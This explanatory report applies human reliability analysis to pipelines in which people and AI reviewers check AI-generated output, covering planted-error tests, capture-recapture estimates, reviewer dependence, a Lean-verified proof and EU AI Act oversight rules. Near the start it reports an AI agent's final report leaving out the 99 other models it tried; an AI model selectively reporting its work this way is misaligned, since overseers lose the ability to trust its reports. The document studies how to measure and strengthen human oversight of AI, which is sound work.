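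Part of the explanation may be that the reviewers did not distinguish well between good and bad reports. The AI reviewer agreed with the majority of the experts on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70%. Two reviewers who passed reports at random, at rates of 86% and 78%, would also agree about 70% of the time. This comparison assumes that the AI reviewer passed those 40 reports at its usual rate. Miao and colleagues use a different statistic and describe the agreement as moderate.

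But even a perfect reviewer could not have detected the selection from the final report, because the report left out the other 99 models. A reviewer needs the full log of what the agent tried. Miao and colleagues also propose having other agents analyse the same data many times to work out how often a reasonable analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. This would show whether the result was unusual, although those agents could share a bias.

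### Mechanical checks

Some checks do not depend on a reviewer's judgement. A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. An executable specification is a set of such tests that describes what the program should do. Running these tests can expose an error that looks reasonable to someone reading only the code.

Zietsman (2026) planted errors in short programs and compared AI reviewers with executable specifications, which caught every error. One program broke a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis, and four AI reviewers each missed the error in all five of their reviews. Another program swapped the fuel reserves required for jets and propeller aircraft, and Claude confidently described the swapped values as the correct rule in all five reviews.

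This comparison favoured the specifications, because their writer already knew where the errors were, and it covered only 15 programs. AI reviewers found all five errors in the first set, which were common programming mistakes. They had difficulty when the correct rule was not in the code. In an early version of one experiment, comments in the code stated the rule, and Zietsman removed them because the reviewer could compare the code with the comments. An organisation can therefore help an AI reviewer by giving it the requirements, even if nobody turns them into tests.

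A formal proof covers every case, while tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. People and AI systems can write mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, too much for any human to digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day.

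The kernel rules out any gap or invalid step in a proof, however long it is and however convincing a mistake might look to a person. But it does not check whether the proof is of the statement people meant to prove. Menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* explains that code can run correctly without answering the intended question if someone has weakened or changed the statement. People therefore had to confirm that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis.

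The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because it already existed. Loeffler and Stoll, who describe the work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), wrote it for Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof, so Claude and Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit their argument. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked whether the proof could be used to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. This test might have failed if the formal statement had been subtly wrong.

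A proof can also assume its own conclusion. Lean can list the assumptions behind a result, but people must decide whether to accept them. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms.

The checker could have a fault, so the verifiers used several, written by different people in different programming languages. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to assume such programs fail independently. But two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The verifiers also worked from an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

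Few reports or data analyses have a conclusion that can be stated exactly enough for a script to verify. Scripts can check some parts, such as whether a total is correct or a cited book exists, but not whether the book supports the claim. In Gao and Xiao's pipeline, scripts could confirm that an agent had run every planned analysis, but another agent had to judge which analyses were defensible. Each paper had only one judge, so nobody knows how much the results would change with a different one.

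## Estimating how many errors escape a review pipeline for automated output

Published catch rates are a poor guide to how many errors a particular pipeline lets through, because they vary widely with the reviewer, the material and the kind of error. An organisation can get a better estimate by following the steps of human reliability analysis: break the work into stages, identify what could go wrong at each, and find out how often the later checks fail. With automated output, the organisation can measure many of the rates that a nuclear assessor has to take from a handbook.

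### Mapping the stages

A map of the pipeline should show what each reviewer receives and which errors never reach them. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes a ten-stage pipeline in which Claude does much of a systematic review, from drafting the search to writing the paper, and people make decisions at five points. Claude screens each abstract twice, and a person resolves any disagreement, so a relevant study that Claude rejects both times never reaches a person. Lin and Yeh acknowledge that running one model twice measures how stable its decisions are and does not replace two independent reviewers.

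Claude also extracts numbers from the studies, and people review the items that the pipeline flags. The flagging depends partly on Claude's confidence scores, which nobody has checked against its actual accuracy, so a wrong number with a high score may go into the analysis without review. An organisation with a pipeline like this should test it with relevant studies that look irrelevant and wrong numbers that look plausible.

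The map also needs to include what the pipeline discards. Suppose an AI reviewer reports 1,000 possible errors and a filter drops 400 of them as false alarms. If 12 of the remaining 600 are wrong, the error rate among those 600 is 2%, even if 60 of the dropped reports were real errors. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) argues that a run is incomplete until someone has audited the dropped items, and describes a review tool whose filter deletes items without keeping a list, count or log.

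### Measuring each layer

Suppose an organisation plants 200 errors in an AI's output. An AI reviewer catches 120, and a person who sees its comments catches 24 of the other 80. The person's conditional miss rate is 56/80, or 70%, and 28% of the planted errors escape.

To interpret the 70%, the organisation also needs to know how often people miss errors in general. It can measure this by sending a random sample of the same material to reviewers who do not see the AI's comments. Suppose these blind reviewers miss 40% of all the planted errors, but 60% of those that the AI missed. The rise from 40% to 60% shows that some errors are hard for both people and the AI. The further rise to 70% comes from seeing the AI's comments. Hiding the comments could remove only this last increase. Reducing the other misses would require a reviewer with different knowledge or better access to the sources.

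Planted errors have to go in before the first review layer. Planting them just before the last layer requires fewer errors, because no earlier reviewer removes any, but it overstates how well the last reviewer performs. In normal operation, the earlier layers remove many of the easy errors first.

This kind of test can require about 100 errors that the earlier layer missed to measure a conditional miss rate to within about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. If that layer misses 20% of errors, the organisation has to plant about 500.

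Somebody also has to decide whether a reviewer's comment describes a planted error. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) used AI judges for this in a test on 47 software design documents. To measure how often the judges gave credit wrongly, the researchers also asked them to look for six sham errors per document, which nobody had planted. Suppose judges credit a reviewer with 20% of the planted errors and 10% of the sham ones, and recognise 90% of genuine catches. The corrected catch rate is (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 12.5%. This correction assumes that judges treat a reviewer's ordinary comments as they treat the test comments.

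Catch rates for natural errors provide a check on those for planted errors. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared an AI judge with human reviewers on the same conversations, in which AI agents handled transactions. The judge caught 22% of the recurring problems that the reviewers confirmed in one batch, and none of the 23 defects they confirmed in another. These figures exclude problems that both the judge and the reviewers missed, so the judge's true catch rate may be lower.

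An organisation can do the same with its finished output. Suppose a careful reviewer, working blind and with access to all the sources, checks 300 of 10,000 finished items and finds errors in six, or 2%. If this reviewer catches 60% of errors in planted tests, the corrected rate is about 3.3%, or about 330 of the 10,000 items. This is probably still too low, because errors that have already passed several reviewers are likely to be harder to catch than planted ones. The sample is also small, so before the correction, six errors in 300 items are compatible with a rate from 0.7% to 4.3%. Even a sample with no errors would be compatible with a rate of up to 1%.

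### Capture-recapture

Two reviewers' results can also be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Petersen devised it in 1896 for fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and Lincoln did so independently in 1930 for waterfowl (Webster and Kemp, 2012, *Estimating Omissions from Searches*). Software researchers began using it for inspections in 1992 (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*).

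Suppose two reviewers read the same report separately. One finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 40 of the first reviewer's 60 errors, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer found two-thirds of all the errors, the total must be 75, because 50 is two-thirds of 75. In general,

estimated total = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second) / errors found by both

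which here is 60 × 50/40 = 75. The reviewers found 70 different errors between them, so about 5 remain. With counts this small, the estimate has a standard error of about 3, even if all the assumptions hold.

The main assumption is that an error the first reviewer found is no easier for the second reviewer to find than any other error. This assumption fails when the reviewers share blind spots. If the report contained another 25 errors that neither reviewer could see, the reviewers' counts would not change, and the estimate would still be 5 unfound errors when the true number was 30.

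The estimate of escaped errors can be badly wrong even when every error has some chance of being found. In the earlier example of easy and hard defects, each reviewer would find 895 of the 1,000 defects, and both would find the same 828, so the estimated total would be 967, only 3% too low. But together the reviewers would have found 962 different defects, so the estimate would be 5 escapes when there were really 38.

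AI reviewers can produce the same problem. In Song's experiment with 150 planted errors, one Claude review found 56 and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Together they found 85, so 35 were found by both. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 56 × 64/35, or about 102, which would leave 17 errors unfound, but the two reviews had actually missed 65.

The estimate also depends on how people match the two lists. If the reviewers in the first example described five of their 40 shared errors so differently that nobody recognised the match, the estimated number of unfound errors would rise from 5 to nearly 11. False alarms raise the estimate too, because usually only one reviewer reports them. If the reviewers specialise in different kinds of error, they will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

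In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested several versions of the method on documents that had 15 to 29 known defects and had been inspected by NASA software professionals. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, but with three inspectors its estimate of the total was typically 27% too low. The percentage error in the number of unfound defects must have been larger.

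Two reviewers may still be enough to decide whether another review is needed. El Emam and Laitenberger found that, with two inspectors, using an estimate that allows for their different abilities led to better decisions than never reinspecting. A high estimate is a good reason for another review, provided the reviewers' lists of errors were matched correctly, but a low estimate is weak evidence that few errors remain.

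The method gives no estimate if the reviewers found no errors in common. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's account of working with AI, applies it to documents that Claude built and another tool audited. For errors such as false citations and wrong arithmetic, it puts Claude's detection probability at about 0 and the auditor's at about 1, and concludes that the two together detect everything. But if the only known errors are those the auditor found, the auditor's calculated detection rate will be 100% however many it missed.

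Planted errors can take the place of one reviewer. If a reviewer finds 16 of 20 planted errors (80%) and 40 natural ones, the estimate is 40/0.8 = 50 natural errors, of which 10 remain. Harlan Mills proposed this for software in 1972, but critics objected that planted errors are much easier to find. If the reviewer finds only half of the natural errors, 40 remain instead of 10.

### Dependence in a mammogram study

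When the first layer's misses are known, the dependence formula from THERP can show how much the second layer adds. Sossavi and colleagues report these counts for radiologists who reviewed first readings by an AI or a colleague. First readers missed a cancer in 52 readings, and second readers also missed it in 32 of those, a conditional miss rate of 62%.

The formula also needs the second readers' basic miss rate, k, which the study did not measure. A reasonable substitute is 15.7%, the average miss rate of the human first readers, who worked without seeing anyone else's results. With this value, Yang and Park's formula gives

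a = 100 × (32 − 52 × 0.157)/(52 × (1 − 0.157)) ≈ 54

so the dependence is about 54%, close to the 50% that THERP calls high. The choice of k matters less here than in Yang and Park's own study. If k were 5%, the result would be 60%, and if it were 30%, the result would be 45%.

Chance matters more. If the 52 readings were independent, the 95% range for dependence would be about 38 to 69%. The true uncertainty is greater because several readers missed the same cancers. The study lists 15 cancers that at least one human first reader missed and eight that the AI missed, so the 52 readings involved at most 23 different cancers.

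The 54% also combines two effects. Second readers saw the first reader's boxes, so unmarked areas may have looked safe to them, and some of the cancers were probably hard for any reader to detect. The study cannot separate these effects because it had no blind second readings. Its high proportion of cancers may also have made the readers more alert than usual, so the result may not hold in ordinary screening.

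### Two calculations that assume independence

Some published estimates for AI pipelines leave out dependence. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) responds to researchers who judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that such a model could still be valuable as a second check. He calculates that if a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%, both miss only 6% (0.20 × 0.30). THERP's equations show how this figure changes with dependence.

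| Dependence | Share of the person's misses that the AI also misses | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 30% | 6.0% |
| Low | 33.5% | 6.7% |
| Moderate | 40% | 8.0% |
| High | 65% | 13.0% |
| Complete | 100% | 20.0% |

Radpour's main point holds, because even with high dependence the AI reduces missed hazards from 20% to 13%. But that is only half the 14-point improvement Radpour calculates. Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but expects them to be rare when the AI only advises or audits, since a model does not get tired or distracted. That is a good reason to expect less overlap in lapses of attention, but it does not apply to hazards that neither the person nor the AI has learned to recognise.

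The calculation also counts a hazard as caught once the AI reports it. If the person wrongly dismissed a quarter of the AI's correct warnings, the 14-point gain would fall to 10.5 points, even with independent errors. False alarms make such dismissals more likely, though Radpour treats them as a minor inconvenience.

Lin and Yeh calculate how errors accumulate from stage to stage. If each of ten stages is 95% accurate and errors are independent, an item has about a 60% chance of passing through all ten correctly (0.95¹⁰). Lin and Yeh call this assumption naive and say the result substantially overstates the problem. People correct some errors along the way, many errors do not cause others, and the statistical stages use ordinary software rather than a language model.

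Dependence between stages improves the result here, whereas dependence between reviewers in a chain makes it worse. If the same difficult 5% of items went wrong at every stage, the other 95% would come through correctly. If no item went wrong more than once, only 50% would be correct at the end. Final accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 50% to 95% for the same stage accuracies. Adding a check that caught 60% of the errors at each stage would reduce the error rate per stage from 5% to 2% and, if errors were independent, raise the estimated final accuracy from 60% to 82%.

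None of these figures measures the chance that the final report is right. Losing one small study may leave a systematic review's conclusion unchanged, while a single wrong number from a large study could reverse it. A badly designed search affects every later stage. An organisation should therefore count the errors that change its conclusions separately from the rest.

### What carries over from human reliability analysis

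Breaking a task into steps and applying the dependence formula work as well for software as for people. For an AI reviewer, the equivalents of performance shaping factors include its instructions, its tools and the documents it can consult. In the test on astrophysics papers, a detailed prompt tripled Gemini's catch rate, a larger effect than many of the factors in HEART. But nobody has established general multipliers for AI reviewers, and a change that helps one model may not help another.

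Published error probabilities do not carry over to the review of AI output. THERP's figures for checkers apply only to things a person can observe directly, whereas most reviewers of AI output have to interpret what they read. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limitations. Organisations have less reason to guess the error rates of AI reviewers, because they can run them on hundreds of planted errors at little cost. They need many different errors, because repeating the same few mainly shows how consistent the model is.

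An AI's error rate can also change suddenly if a company replaces the model behind a pipeline. Lin and Yeh list the withdrawal of old models as an unsolved problem for their own pipeline. A new version could catch the same share of errors as the old one but miss different ones that are harder for people to see, so more errors would escape. The organisation should therefore repeat the test of the whole pipeline, including the people, whenever the model, its instructions or the type of material changes. It should also keep the planted errors private, because a later model might learn them from its training data.

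### Ordering the review queue

Few organisations can have people check everything, so the order of review matters. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, tested a way to put the most likely errors first, using two datasets of English sentences translated into formal logic. About 42% of the translations were wrong. A language model labelled each translation correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposed a replacement for any it did not label correct. People would review the uncertain translations first, then those labelled incorrect, and finally those labelled correct.

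With the best model, the first dataset reached 90% accuracy after review of 20% of the items, and the second after review of 5%. With the original datasets in random order, reviewers would have had to check 76% of the items to reach 90%. But much of this gain came from the model's replacements rather than the order of review. In the second dataset, 58% of the items were correct at the start, so reviewing 5% could have raised accuracy to at most 63%. The model must have supplied the other 27 percentage points. Measuring the benefit of ordering alone would require a comparison with random review of the same replacements.

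The reviewer in this test was also a simulation that corrected every error it was shown. Real reviewers would miss some, and might accept the model's proposed replacements too readily. Those replacements can be wrong. When Brunello and colleagues ran the system on a third dataset, which was already correct, it introduced errors into up to 5% of the items.

About half of the items in the first two datasets were approved, and more than 97% of those were correct. In a batch of 10,000 items, that could still leave up to 150 errors that nobody would see if review stopped before the approved group. Reviewers who did reach it would rarely find errors, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. It would be better to mix a random sample of approved items, unmarked, into the front of the queue. This would also show whether the model's approvals are still reliable. Brunello and colleagues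 recommend checking a small calibration set for each new model or dataset.

### European rules on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to have people oversee AI systems. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

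The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt policing, border control, migration and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

These obligations do not apply yet, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as biometrics, recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the rules for the first group were originally due to apply in August 2026. Systems already on the market by the new dates will generally be covered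 only if their design later changes significantly, although a separate provision covers systems that public authorities use.

The requirement for two people could have much less effect than it appears to. It calls for separate verification but does not require the second person to be unaware of the first person's conclusion. If each person alone would accept 10% of wrong matches, high dependence between them would raise the share that both accept from 1%, the figure for independent checks, to 5.5%. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, suggests that automatic log entries for the two verifications could be sufficient. However, hospital records of double-checks show that such entries can reveal little about whether the second person worked independently.

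The rule also covers only matches, so nobody is required to look for people the system failed to recognise. Requiring both verifiers to agree will reduce false matches but also reject some correct ones. To find out whether the second verifier catches false matches that the first missed, an organisation could hide the first verdict from the second verifier and mix known false matches into the queue.
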